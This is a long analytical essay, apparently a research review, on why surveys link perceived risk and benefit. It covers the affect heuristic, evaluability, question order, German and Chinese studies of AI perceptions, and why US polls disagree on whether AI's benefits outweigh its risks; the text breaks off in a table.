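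The median estimate was 30,000 deaths after people tried to recall eight cases and 25,000 after they tried to recall two. The pictures had no significant effect. Efendić concludes that availability may matter more than affect in judgments of risk.

The comparison between feeling and recall was uneven, as he partly concedes. The pictures lowered people's feelings only from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Causes of death are already unpleasant, and a photograph cannot make stomach cancer seem much worse. The recall task was weak too, since people could not think of a single case in 63% of the trials. Asking for eight cases also implies that eight is a reasonable number to know, which could raise estimates even if people recalled no more examples. A further analysis suggested that recalling more cases made people feel worse, and that feeling worse raised their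 estimates, but the result was barely distinguishable from zero.

Higher estimates were not less accurate. The median guess for homicide was 145,000 deaths a year, when the true figure was about 19,000. For heart attacks, the median guess was 10,000, when the true figure was about 112,000. Anything that raises all estimates makes overestimates less accurate and underestimates more accurate.

Participants judged only risks, so the experiment can't show why risk and benefit are linked. Availability does not explain the link well. In both passage experiments, reassuring information about risks raised the benefit ratings, although it should have drawn attention away from the benefits if reading about risks makes people think of accidents instead. Availability is a better explanation of how high a risk estimate is when nobody has mentioned anything else. The participants also estimated numbers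 of deaths instead of giving ratings, so the experiment is more relevant to probabilities than the passage experiments are.

### A wish to be consistent

The remaining explanation is that being in a study affects how participants answer. A student who has just lowered her rating of nuclear power's risks may feel that she ought to rate its benefits higher, or may guess that the researchers expect it. Efendić and colleagues removed participants who guessed the hypothesis, which addresses the most obvious form of this problem but not the possibility that people simply want their answers to be consistent. Finucane and colleagues compare their result to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of something improves people's opinion of each of its qualities. A preference for consistent answers would be hard to distinguish from this effect.

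Unlike the other explanations, consistency requires two answers, so an experimenter can test it by asking for only one. Someone who reads about the risks of nuclear power and rates only its benefits has no earlier answer about risk to be consistent with, so the spillover should shrink. The affect heuristic predicts no change in the spillover and netting predicts a larger spillover, for the same reasons as when a survey drops one of its questions. In both passage experiments, every participant rated both risk and benefit before and after reading, so neither experiment can show how much of the spillover depends on giving both answers.

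## Does asking about risk or benefit alone inflate the answer?

Dropping the benefit question from a survey should change people's risk ratings less than a persuasive passage would. The best-known reason to expect any effect comes from research on consumer choice, which finds that people often value a thing differently when they see it by itself.

### Things seen alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. Some saw one dictionary and some saw two side by side, and all of them said how much they would pay. Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* gives the average prices:

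| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered clearly more for the larger one. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the smaller, intact one. That difference was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was.

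Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who see only one dictionary therefore have to rely on the cover's condition, while those who see two can also compare the number of entries.

He tested this with two CD changers, which are players that hold several discs. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Distortion figures mean nothing to most people, so he told half of the 202 students that changers on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average prices:

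| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range not given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range not given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range preferred the better sound either way. One line of background information had done the job of a side-by-side comparison.

People don't always overrate what they see in isolation, though these experiments are sometimes taken to show that they do. Seeing a dictionary alone raised the price of A by $5 but lowered the price of B by $7. In another experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. When they knew nothing about the scale, they gave applicants with scores of 1,100 and 1,400 average ratings of 5.1 and 5.8. When they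 knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Students who could not tell what a score meant stayed near the middle, which helped the weakest applicant and hurt the strongest. If AI's risks are similarly hard to evaluate, people asked about them alone should give middling ratings, which could be higher or lower than the ratings they would give with more information.

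One experiment on gambles comes closer to the question of risks and benefits, because it added a drawback to something that had only an upside. According to Read the Sequences, Paul Slovic and colleagues had people rate the attractiveness of a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, and the average rating was 9.4. Another version added a 29 in 36 chance of losing 5 cents, which made the gamble strictly worse, but its average rating was 14.9. When the choice was between the original gamble and a certain $2, 33% chose the gamble. When it was between the worse gamble and a certain $2, 60.8% chose the gamble. $9 is hard to judge on its own, but it is obviously good next to a loss of 5 cents. Mentioning the downside made the upside look better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if asking about benefits alone inflated them. The result may not carry over to AI, because people don't consider AI's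 risks as trivial as losing 5 cents, and because the participants rated the whole gamble instead of the prize.

It is also unclear which way of asking gives the better answer. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post on preference reversals collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, raises the question of when separate evaluation is better. In one example, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, while another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People rate the second candidate higher when they judge the two separately, but prefer the first when they judge them together. Comparison makes the number of jobs meaningful, but it can also draw attention to differences that hardly matter, as when a shopper comparing sound distortion figures pays extra for an improvement she will never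 hear.

The dictionary and CD changer experiments varied how many options people saw, and none of this research tested the effect of judging one attribute of an option instead of two. Evaluability therefore gives reason to think that context matters, but it does not predict how removing the benefit question would affect a risk rating.

### Risk and benefit rated by different people

Skagerlund and colleagues tested this directly in the first of their two studies. Earlier researchers had usually found the inverse correlation between risk and benefit by asking the same people about both, so it could have been a by-product of that method. Skagerlund and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no study had yet verified that separate judgments show the same pattern.

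Their 602 participants were Swedes aged 19 to 35. They rated the 64 activities online, without a time limit, for $5. The activities ranged from taking ecstasy and buying stocks to playing chess. The researchers removed 27 people with invalid answers, such as a 1 for every activity. That left 195 people who had rated only risk, 193 who had rated only benefit and 187 who had rated both.

The inverse correlation between risk and benefit was almost the same in both formats. Across the averages of the 64 activities, it was −0.86 when different people judged risk and benefit and −0.85 when the same people judged both. The correlation was also negative within each type of activity, from −0.92 for health to −0.35 for recreation, where many activities have little obvious risk or benefit.

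People's attempts to make their two answers consistent cannot explain the inverse correlation, because it also appeared in the averages from people who gave only one kind of rating. Fox-Glassman and Weber found a correlation of about +0.07 when they asked separate groups about risks and benefits. Skagerlund and colleagues also asked separate groups but found an inverse correlation, so separate groups alone cannot explain its absence in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study. The choice of activities and the instruction to judge gross risks and benefits are more plausible explanations.

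Skagerlund and colleagues conclude that participants probably relied on affect in every condition. That is possible, but the group averages would look much the same if people simply knew that ecstasy is more dangerous and less useful than reading. The researchers also warn against drawring strong conclusions about individuals from averages. In the joint group, the correlation between each person's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.50. This correlation can't be calculated for people who rated only risk or only benefit, so the experiment cannot show whether asking about both strengthens the link between the two within individuals.

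In the second study, the inverse correlation was weaker among students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The result held after controlling for general intelligence, but there were only 41 students.

Neither correlation shows whether asking about risk alone inflates the risk ratings, because a correlation stays the same when every rating rises by the same amount. Detecting inflation requires comparing the average ratings.

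### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

Skagerlund and colleagues compared the averages with an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference just because the data are noisy. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a chosen margin, which the researchers set at half a standard deviation of the mean ratings. The differences for both risk and benefit were significantly smaller than this margin (p = 0.006 for each).

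The standard deviation here measures how much the activities differ from one another. The paper reports each activity's averages only for its second study, which used nearly the same list. Average risk ratings in that study ranged from 1.42 for reading to 6.28 for taking ecstasy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half a standard deviation of the activity averages is about 0.63 points for risk and 0.56 for benefit. This margin would have been narrower if the researchers had left out the most dangerous and the safest activities, but the amount of inflation that matters would have been the same.

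The design makes the margin more generous than it looks. The joint group rated all 64 activities on one attribute before rating them on the other. Half of its members rated risk first, so they gave their risk ratings before seeing any benefit questions, much as the risk-only group did. Having already judged the benefits could affect only the other half's risk ratings. Those ratings would have had to shift by about 1.26 points on average to move the whole group's average by 0.63.

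That would be a very large effect. In the larger replication of the nuclear power experiment, the strongest spillover from one judgment to the other was 1.01 points on a 10-point scale, or about 0.67 points on this one. So the first block of questions could have influenced the second as much as a persuasive passage does, and the two formats could still have passed the equivalence test.

The difference that Skagerlund and colleagues actually found seems to have been much smaller than the margin, though. They do not give its size, but their test statistics allow an estimate. The test treated the 64 averages from each format as two unrelated samples, so the standard error of the difference was √(2/64), or about 0.177, standard deviations. Two identical averages would have produced a t value of 0.5 ÷ 0.177 = 2.83. The reported value for risk was 2.57, so

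difference = 0.5 − (2.57 × 0.177) ≈ 0.046 standard deviations,

or about 0.06 points. For benefit, t was 2.54, which also gives about 0.06 points. (This assumes that the researchers based the margin on the same standard deviation as the test, and that the activities varied about as much as in the second study.) The t values do not show which format had the higher ratings. Even if the whole difference came from the half of the joint group that had already answered the other questionnaire, their ratings moved by only about 0.12 points.

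Chance could have hidden a somewhat larger effect. The test used activities rather than people as its unit of analysis, so it didn't account for random assignment possibly putting more cautious people in one group. If people's average ratings across the 64 activities have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two groups of about 190 would usually differ by up to 0.14 points by chance. A measured difference of 0.06 would then be compatible with a true difference of about 0.2, and with an effect of about 0.4 on people who had already rated the other attribute.

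The test was also less precise than it could have been. Both groups rated the same activities, but the test treated the two sets of averages as unrelated, so it counted differences between activities, such as ecstasy and reading, as noise. Comparing each activity's average in one group with its average in the other would have removed that noise. Comparing people in the joint group who rated risk first with those who rated it second would be more useful still. The article does not report this comparison, but its data are available on request.

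Averaging over the whole list could also hide an effect confined to a few activities. If asking about risk alone raised the ratings of ten activities by 0.4 points and left the other 54 unchanged, the overall average would rise by about 0.06 points, which is as large as the difference in the experiment. The correlation would hardly have changed.

The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that people generally give much higher ratings when they judge only risk or only benefit. There could still be a small general effect, or larger effects on particular activities. The experiment also measured ratings rather than probabilities.

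### Which question comes first

In a joint survey, one question has to come first, and it may affect the answer to the other. This is called an order effect. Query theory, which the decision researcher Eric Johnson and colleagues developed, explains some order effects by how memory works.

According to the theory, people often have no ready-made value, so they construct one by asking themselves a series of smaller questions. Someone who is asked how risky a technology is might first think about what could go wrong and then about what it is good for. Recalling some thoughts makes it harder to recall others, so the first question brings up more thoughts than the second. Her judgment depends on the balance of these thoughts, and therefore on which question she considered first.

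Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested this in 2007 with objects such as coffee mugs. In such experiments, people just given a mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as other people require to choose cash over the same mug. According to query theory, this happens because owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, while the others think first of reasons to take the money. The researchers eliminated the gap by changing the order in which participants considered these reasons.

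The theory gives some support to the idea that asking about risks or benefits alone inflates the answer. It predicts that someone asked only about AI's risks will think of the dangers first and then think less about the benefits. But it predicts the same for anyone who gets the risk question first in a joint survey. Asking about both should therefore lower the risk rating only when the benefit question comes first.

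For example, suppose people rate AI's risk at 5.0 on average when they rate it first and at 4.6 when they have just rated AI's benefits. A risk-only survey would produce an average of 5.0. A joint survey that randomized the order would produce 4.8, so the two formats would differ by only half of the order effect. A joint survey that always started with risk would also produce 5.0, so comparing it with the risk-only survey would not reveal the order effect. If rating risk first also lowers benefit ratings, that joint survey would produce a lower benefit rating than a benefit-only survey would.

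Skagerlund and colleagues' experiment was not well suited to detecting this. People who started with benefit rated dozens of other activities between judging the benefit of skydiving and judging its risk. In the mug experiments, people valued the mug soon after listing their thoughts about it. Many polls about AI are closer to the mug experiments, since the risk and benefit questions are often next to each other, so the order could matter more in those polls than it did in the Swedish experiment.

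Opposing effects could also cancel out and hide the influence of question order. Rating the benefits first could raise the risk rating, while the change in what people recall lowers it.

### Activities with one obvious side

AI was not on the Swedish list, and the activities on it differ from AI in a relevant way. In the second study's ratings, none of the 64 activities averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale, on both risk and benefit. The closest were driving a car (3.6 for risk and 4.3 for benefit), having children (3.7 and 4.2) and buying stocks (4.0 and 3.7). Most of the others scored much higher on one measure than the other, such as smoking (5.9 and 1.8) and drinking water (1.7 and 6.0).

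If asking about only risk or only benefit inflates the answer, the inflation should be greatest for activities that people consider both very dangerous and very useful. It should be small for the risk of smoking, because people don't think smoking has many benefits for a 
benefit question to remind them of. Participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study saw surgery, police work and fire fighting as both dangerous and useful, and people who expect both new medicines and large-scale accidents from AI may see it the same way. An average over activities such as chess, bowling and shoplifting is a poor guide to such activities.

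Most of the activities were also familiar. Young Swedes have had years to form opinions of coffee, bicycles and alcohol, so one more question is unlikely to change them. Many people have thought less about the effects of advanced AI. If they form their answers on the spot, as query theory assumes, the surrounding questions influence those answers more.

Finally, everyone in the experiment rated several activities and could compare them. Hsee and colleagues point out that evaluating options in turn partly resembles joint evaluation, because a person may remember the earlier options and compare. A participant who had already rated skydiving and reading had some idea of what a 6 and a 2 meant, whether or not she also rated benefits. Someone answering a poll about AI alone has no other technologies to compare it with, and if the poll also leaves out the benefit question, she gets no reminder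 of what AI might be good for.

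## Are judgments of AI's risks and benefits tied together too?

The Swedish list of activities did not include AI, but Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) studied judgments of it in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years, including "improves our health", "administers justice in legal matters" and "destroys humanity". Each participant received 15 randomly chosen statements.

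Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each statement was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers call this last rating "value". They also asked about the risk to society, but dropped those answers because they correlated with personal risk at 0.93. They converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

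The German survey asked about risks and benefits jointly. Everyone rated the risk and benefit of one statement before moving on to the next, so the two questions were much closer together than in the Swedish experiment. Because nobody rated only risks or only benefits, the survey can show whether the two judgments are linked, but not whether people would judge either one differently if asked about it alone.

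### How strong is the link?

Across the 71 statements, average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.52, compared with about −0.85 for the Swedish activities. The correlation was stronger across people than across statements, at −0.64. People who gave their 15 statements higher risk ratings on average tended to give them lower benefit ratings. Averaging over 15 statements accounts for part of that strength, so a poll with one question about AI's risks and one about its benefits would probably find a weaker link.

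Brauner and colleagues describe the inverse correlation as a cognitive bias in which people play down the benefits of whatever they think is risky. The figure for the statements is poor evidence of this. "Determines warfare" scored 66 for risk and −23 for benefit, while "improves our health" scored 5 and 31, and an unbiased person might well give similar scores. Many of the statements describe good or bad outcomes instead of technologies, so the list itself creates some inverse correlation.

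The choice of statements may also have contributed, as the researchers acknowledge. People who compile such lists look for striking promises and dangers and leave out developments that are neither useful nor risky. This omission can lower the correlation, just as a ban on useless, dangerous activities can raise it. If all four combinations of high or low risk and benefit are equally common, the omission lowers the correlation from 0 to −0.5.

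Even so, 29 of the 71 statements had average ratings above the midpoint for both risk and benefit, whereas none of the 64 Swedish activities did. Self-driving cars scored 36 for risk and 22 for benefit, and medical diagnosis by AI scored 21 and 32. So many statements scored high on both partly because participants rated 68 of them as more risky than safe. But the result also means that AI, unlike most of the Swedish activities, is not obviously just risky or just beneficial.

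It is also hard to tell from the ratings what people mean by "risk". Participants gave "Destroys humanity" an average risk rating of 42, well below the 65 for AI administering justice, and a benefit rating of −29, slightly above the −38 for AI creating valuable works of art. Some may have lowered the risk rating because they thought the destruction of humanity unlikely, and others may have answered carelessly. Either way, these ratings do not measure how much harm people expect if the statement comes true.

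### Does an overall opinion explain the link?

Across the statements, value correlated more closely with benefit (0.90) than with risk (−0.80). Risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the differences in value between statements, and benefit had the larger weight. Brauner and colleagues conclude that people base their opinion of AI more on its benefits than on its risks. According to the affect heuristic, however, the opinion comes first and produces the risk and benefit ratings.

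The correlations allow a rough check of whether people's overall opinion is the only thing that links their risk and benefit ratings. If it is, the correlation between the two ratings should equal the product of their correlations with that opinion. The value rating can stand in for the opinion.

Two further surveys used the same 71 statements. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the German public with 119 academic AI experts, about two-thirds of them in Germany. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covers 60 people from China and 52 from Germany, recruited mostly through personal contacts. In all three surveys, each person rated both risk and benefit.

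| Sample | Correlation across | Risk and value | Benefit and value | Product of the two | Risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public (1,100) | People | −0.75 | 0.87 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| AI experts (119) | People | −0.42 | 0.71 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Small Chinese sample (60) | People | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Small German sample (52) | People | −0.46 | 0.73 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
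| German public | Statements | −0.80 | 0.90 | −0.72 | −0.52 |
| AI experts | Statements | −0.75 | 0.90 | −0.68 | −0.53 |

Across people, the product matches the actual correlation almost exactly in three of the four samples. As the affect heuristic predicts, people who see more risk in AI generally see less benefit, and their overall opinion of AI accounts for nearly all of this relationship.

Across statements, the actual correlation is clearly weaker than the product, so value seems more like a balance between two partly independent judgments. For example, the public gave almost the same value to AI that creates valuable art (−16) and AI that controls what and how we learn (−17). One overall feeling could not have produced both pairs of risk and benefit ratings, because people saw the art as fairly safe but useless (−11 for risk and −38 for benefit), and the control of learning as risky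 but slightly useful (38 for risk and 4 for benefit).

The link across people between judgments of AI's risks and benefits does not prove that feeling comes first. The same link would appear if people started with AI's benefits, formed an overall opinion from them, and then judged the risks to fit that opinion.

Careless answering could also produce the inverse correlation, depending on how the scales were laid out on screen. The 2024 article on the German public lists their ends as "low-risk" to "high-risk", "useful" to "useless" and "positive" to "negative". If the questionnaire used that order, people who always ticked the same end column would have rated everything either low-risk, useful and positive or high-risk, useless and negative. That would strengthen the correlation even if they had no opinion of AI. The 2025 article lists "useless" and "negative" first, and in that layout the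 same habit would have weakened the correlation.

### Experts and the public, China and Germany

On average, the experts rated the statements as less risky than the public did (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). Their risk and benefit ratings were also less strongly correlated across people (−0.30, 95% confidence interval −0.45 to −0.12) than the public's were (−0.67 to −0.60), and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

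Across statements, the correlations were nearly identical for experts (−0.53) and the public (−0.52). Both groups tended to think that the riskier developments were less useful. Across individuals, however, general views of AI's benefits and risks were less strongly correlated among experts than among the public. This may be because experts know more about particular applications or answered more carefully.

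Brauner and colleagues also report that experts give risk less weight than the public does when they judge AI's overall value. This result also depends on the level of analysis, since the difference is much larger across people (weights of −0.20 for experts and −0.36 for the public) than across statements (−0.48 and −0.50).

The comparison between China and Germany is much less certain. The samples are so small that a gap at least as large as the one between −0.50 and −0.34 would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the countries did not differ. Both correlations are calculated across people, so they are not comparable with the −0.52 for the German public, which is calculated across statements.

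The correlation was −0.34 in the small German sample, −0.50 in the Chinese sample and −0.64 in the large German sample, so the two German samples differ more from each other than the small one does from the Chinese one. The large German sample came from a paid online panel and had a median age of 51. The small one had a median age of 25, and most of its members had a degree. In the small German sample, as among the experts, the link was about half as strong as among the general public. Education, interest in the subject or care in answering may therefore matter more than nationality, although the Chinese participants were also highly educated and showed a stronger link than the small German sample.

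### One-sided messages about AI

Framing experiments, which present an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others, come close to repeating the nuclear power experiment with AI as the topic.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,936 US adults to four groups. One group read a "social progress" message that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read a "Pandora's box" message that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The third group read both messages and the fourth read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains such as the Terminator.

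Participants then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 4. Average support was 2.59 after the progress message, 2.41 after the Pandora's box message, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box messages was statistically significant, and it was small. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they did when combined with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who read about progress and saw virtual assistants to 2.22 among those who read about dangers and saw film villains.

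Nobody in this experiment rated AI's risks or benefits, so it cannot show whether reading about the dangers made AI seem less useful. Support is not a good substitute for either rating. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* and found that those who expected more benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but expected benefit did not drive their views on regulating it.

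A single sentence is also a weak message. In an American experiment in May 2024, some participants instead read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's future impact on these areas and on quality of life from 1 ("definitely negative") to 7 ("definitely positive"), and answered a net question, also on a seven-point scale.

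| Article | Change in expected impact | Change in answer to the net question |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Risks | −0.80 | −0.67 |

(Changes are relative to people who read only the definition. Positive numbers mean a more favorable view of AI.)

The article about risks had two to three times as much effect as the article about benefits. This resembles the nuclear power replication, in which information about risk changed judgments of benefit more than information about benefit changed judgments of risk. But the article about risks may simply have been more persuasive, or its claims less familiar.

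Both scales ran from bad to good, so they could not measure the spillover itself. A reader who came to expect more harm from AI would have given a lower score whether or not they also came to expect smaller benefits. Even with separate ratings of risks and benefits, it would have been hard to tell spillover from a direct response to the text, because the article about risks also mentioned some lost benefits. For example, it warned that students might no longer learn to write, which is a reason to doubt AI's value in education as well as to fear it.

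### One attitude or two?

Psychologists who design questionnaires about AI disagree over whether to measure favorable and unfavorable views separately. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) gives each person two scores, one on a positive subscale and one on a negative subscale. Schepman and Rodway (2022) confirmed this structure, and they found it again for a ten-item version in a new British sample of 500 (*Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, which its designers tested on 604 US adults, also has positive and negative items, eight of each.

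Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attitudes Towards AI* that such subscales "merely cover different poles of the same spectrum". Their own questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, has six favorable and six unfavorable items. They reverse the scores on the unfavorable items and combine all twelve into a single score that runs from aversion to enthusiasm.

The choice matters most for ambivalent people, who hold strong positive and negative views at once. A combined score hides their ambivalence, just as a net question does. Someone who scores 5 out of 5 on both the positive and negative sides gets a combined score of 3, as does someone who scores 1 on both. Schepman and Rodway consider public attitudes to AI ambivalent and say that a general scale should capture this.

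But a person who agrees with every item, favorable or not, may not be ambivalent at all. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this habit can make one attitude look like two. Suppose that everyone has a single opinion of AI, which raises their score on the favorable items and lowers it equally on the unfavorable ones. Without any other influence, the two scores would correlate at −1. Now add a tendency to agree that raises both scores and has a quarter of the variance of the opinion. The correlation becomes

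(−1 + 0.25) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = −0.6.

A researcher who saw −0.6 might conclude that positive and negative attitudes are partly separate, although nobody in the example has more than one opinion.

Stein and colleagues found signs of something like this in answers from 490 Americans. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities (factors) that could explain why answers correlate. A single general factor did not fit the answers well, but adding a second factor for the unfavorable items made the fit good. The general factor accounted for 79% of the variation that the items shared and the second factor for 21%. The researchers treat the 21% as an effect of wording and conclude that the scale essentially measures one attitude.

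Other results are mixed. TU Chemnitz's *ATTARI*, the website of the scale's designers, states that several studies support a single dimension. *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* (2026) tested a Polish adaptation on 332 people and found that a single factor did not fit adequately. *Psychometric properties and Turkish adaptation of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)* found that one factor did fit the answers of 370 people, but that scale has only four items, which leaves little room for a second factor.

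Factor analysis alone cannot settle the dispute, because ambivalence and a habit of agreeing have the same effect on the ATTARI-12. Both lead people to agree with favorable and unfavorable items alike, so the 21% could be a wording effect, real ambivalence or a mixture. To separate them, a questionnaire would need favorable and unfavorable statements about benefits, and favorable and unfavorable statements about harms:

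| | Agreeing is favorable to AI | Agreeing is unfavorable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **About benefits** | AI will cure many diseases | AI will do little for medicine |
| **About harms** | AI will rarely cause accidents | AI will cause many accidents |

The second factor comes from wording if the answers group by column, and from people judging benefits and harms separately if they group by row.

Members of the small German sample completed the GAAIS as well as rating the 71 statements. Their negative subscale scores correlated at 0.40 with perceived risk and −0.22 with perceived benefit, while their positive subscale scores correlated at 0.45 with perceived benefit and −0.12 with perceived risk. The risk and benefit ratings did not ask anyone to agree or disagree, so a habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain why each subscale correlated more strongly with the matching rating. However, only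 the 0.45 correlation was statistically significant, and in the Chinese sample neither subscale was clearly related to either rating.

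## Why do polls disagree about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks?

In June 2025, 50% of US adults told Pew Research Center that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse. Two months earlier, Ipsos (2025) had found that 42% of Americans agreed and 41% disagreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks." Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and the people surveyed.

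### The questions side by side

Some pollsters ask people to rate AI's risks and benefits separately. In Pew Research Center's June survey of 5,023 adults, *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, and 25% rated its benefits that way. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report similar ratings from 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025. On five-point scales, 49% chose one of the top two points for risk to society, and 26% did so for benefit.

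Other pollsters ask respondents for a single overall judgment of AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's question about concern and excitement. In 2026, overall judgments were requested by Pew Research Center (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Verasight (*No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026), Research!America (*As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts*, 2026) and NBC News (reported by The Washington Times, 2026).

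| Poll | What people judged | For AI | Against AI | Middle or unsure | "For" among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | Whether AI in daily life makes them "more excited than concerned" or the reverse | 10% | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on society over 20 years, positive or negative | 16% | 40% | 44% | 29% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Impact on the US over 10 years, positive or negative | 18% | 39% | 43% | 32% |
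| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Whether benefits outweigh costs or the reverse | 34% | 57% | 9% | 37% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on them personally over 20 years | 23% | 31% | 46% | 43% |
| Research!America, January 2026 | Whether AI has "tremendous potential" to improve "my life" or presents "significant risks to my quality of life" | 43% | 49% | 9% | 47% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" (agree or disagree) | 35% | 37% | 27% | 49% |
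| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks" (agree or disagree) | 42% | 41% | 17% | 51% |

In the last column, which leaves out people in the middle, the balance of opinion ranges from 17% to 51%. But the two most similar questions, Pew's on society and Annenberg's on the US, produced nearly the same answers, even though the pollsters specified different time horizons and asked the questions four months apart.

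### The middle option

Pew and NBC News interviewed people within about two weeks of each other in early 2026. NBC's poll was reported as showing that a majority of voters think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while Pew's showed that four in ten adults expect a negative impact. Among people who took a side, NBC's voters were slightly less hostile to AI than Pew's adults (63% against AI, compared with 71%), although these results make them sound more hostile.

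The polls probably disagree mainly because Pew offered two answers that favored neither side: "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose, and "not sure", which 13% chose. Only 9% of NBC's respondents ended up on neither side. Pew's figures would match NBC's if 18 points of that undecided 44% moved to the favorable side and 17 points to the unfavorable side, which means the two polls agree if people in the middle split about evenly when pressed. This is only a reconstruction, since NBC interviewed only registered voters and used different wording. Confirming it would require giving each version to a random half of one sample.

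Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI because the subject isn't at the front of most people's minds, and that about a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions. These respondents have no opinion to report, and some of them would pick an answer anyway if "not sure" weren't offered.

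### Agreeing with a statement

The two polls at the bottom of the table, which had the results most favorable to AI, both asked whether people agreed with a statement in AI's favor. Someone who thinks the benefits and risks are equal should disagree that the benefits outweigh the risks, so the 41% who disagreed with Ipsos's statement don't all think the drawbacks are larger.

It also gives an advantage to whichever side the statement favors, because of some people's habit of agreeing. Eom and colleagues' survey offers a rough measure of this, since the same people responded to two opposite statements about using AI in science and technology:

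| Using AI will make life… | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "better for the average person" | 45% | 26% |
| "worse for the average person" | 35% | 35% |

With consistent answers, everyone who agreed with the first statement would disagree with the second. Instead, 45% took the favorable side on the first and 35% on the second. Averaging the two gives 40% favorable and 30% unfavorable, so the positive wording seems to have added about 5 points to one side and taken about 5 from the other. A correction of the same size would turn Ipsos's 42–41 into roughly 37–46. (Some people may sincerely believe that AI will make life both better and worse, in different respects. In that case the correction is too large.)

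Even after averaging, these respondents leaned towards AI making life better. Yet when they rated AI's effects on the average American, 35% put the risk on the top two steps of the scale and only 23% put the benefit there. One possible explanation is that the phrase "in science and technology" brought medicine to mind. Another is that people call something "risky" if it could go badly wrong, even when they expect it to turn out well. If so, a poll in which risk ratings exceed benefit ratings does not show that the public expects net harm.

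### Products, society and oneself

Ipsos's statement was about "products and services using artificial intelligence", a phrase that suggests chatbots and phone apps more than unemployment or war. People who cite the data tend to drop that wording. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes rising agreement with the statement as an increase in "optimism" and as a view about "the benefits of AI".

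The phrase may matter less than it appears to. Verasight's statement was about AI in general and mentioned risks instead of drawbacks, yet 49% of those who took a side favored AI, compared with 51% for Ipsos. The two polls were a year apart, so a change in opinion could have hidden some effect of the wording.

The evidence is better that it matters whose risks and benefits people judge. Eom and colleagues asked the same respondents about three targets on the same scales:

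| AI's effects on… | Top two steps for risk | Top two steps for benefit |
|---|---|---|
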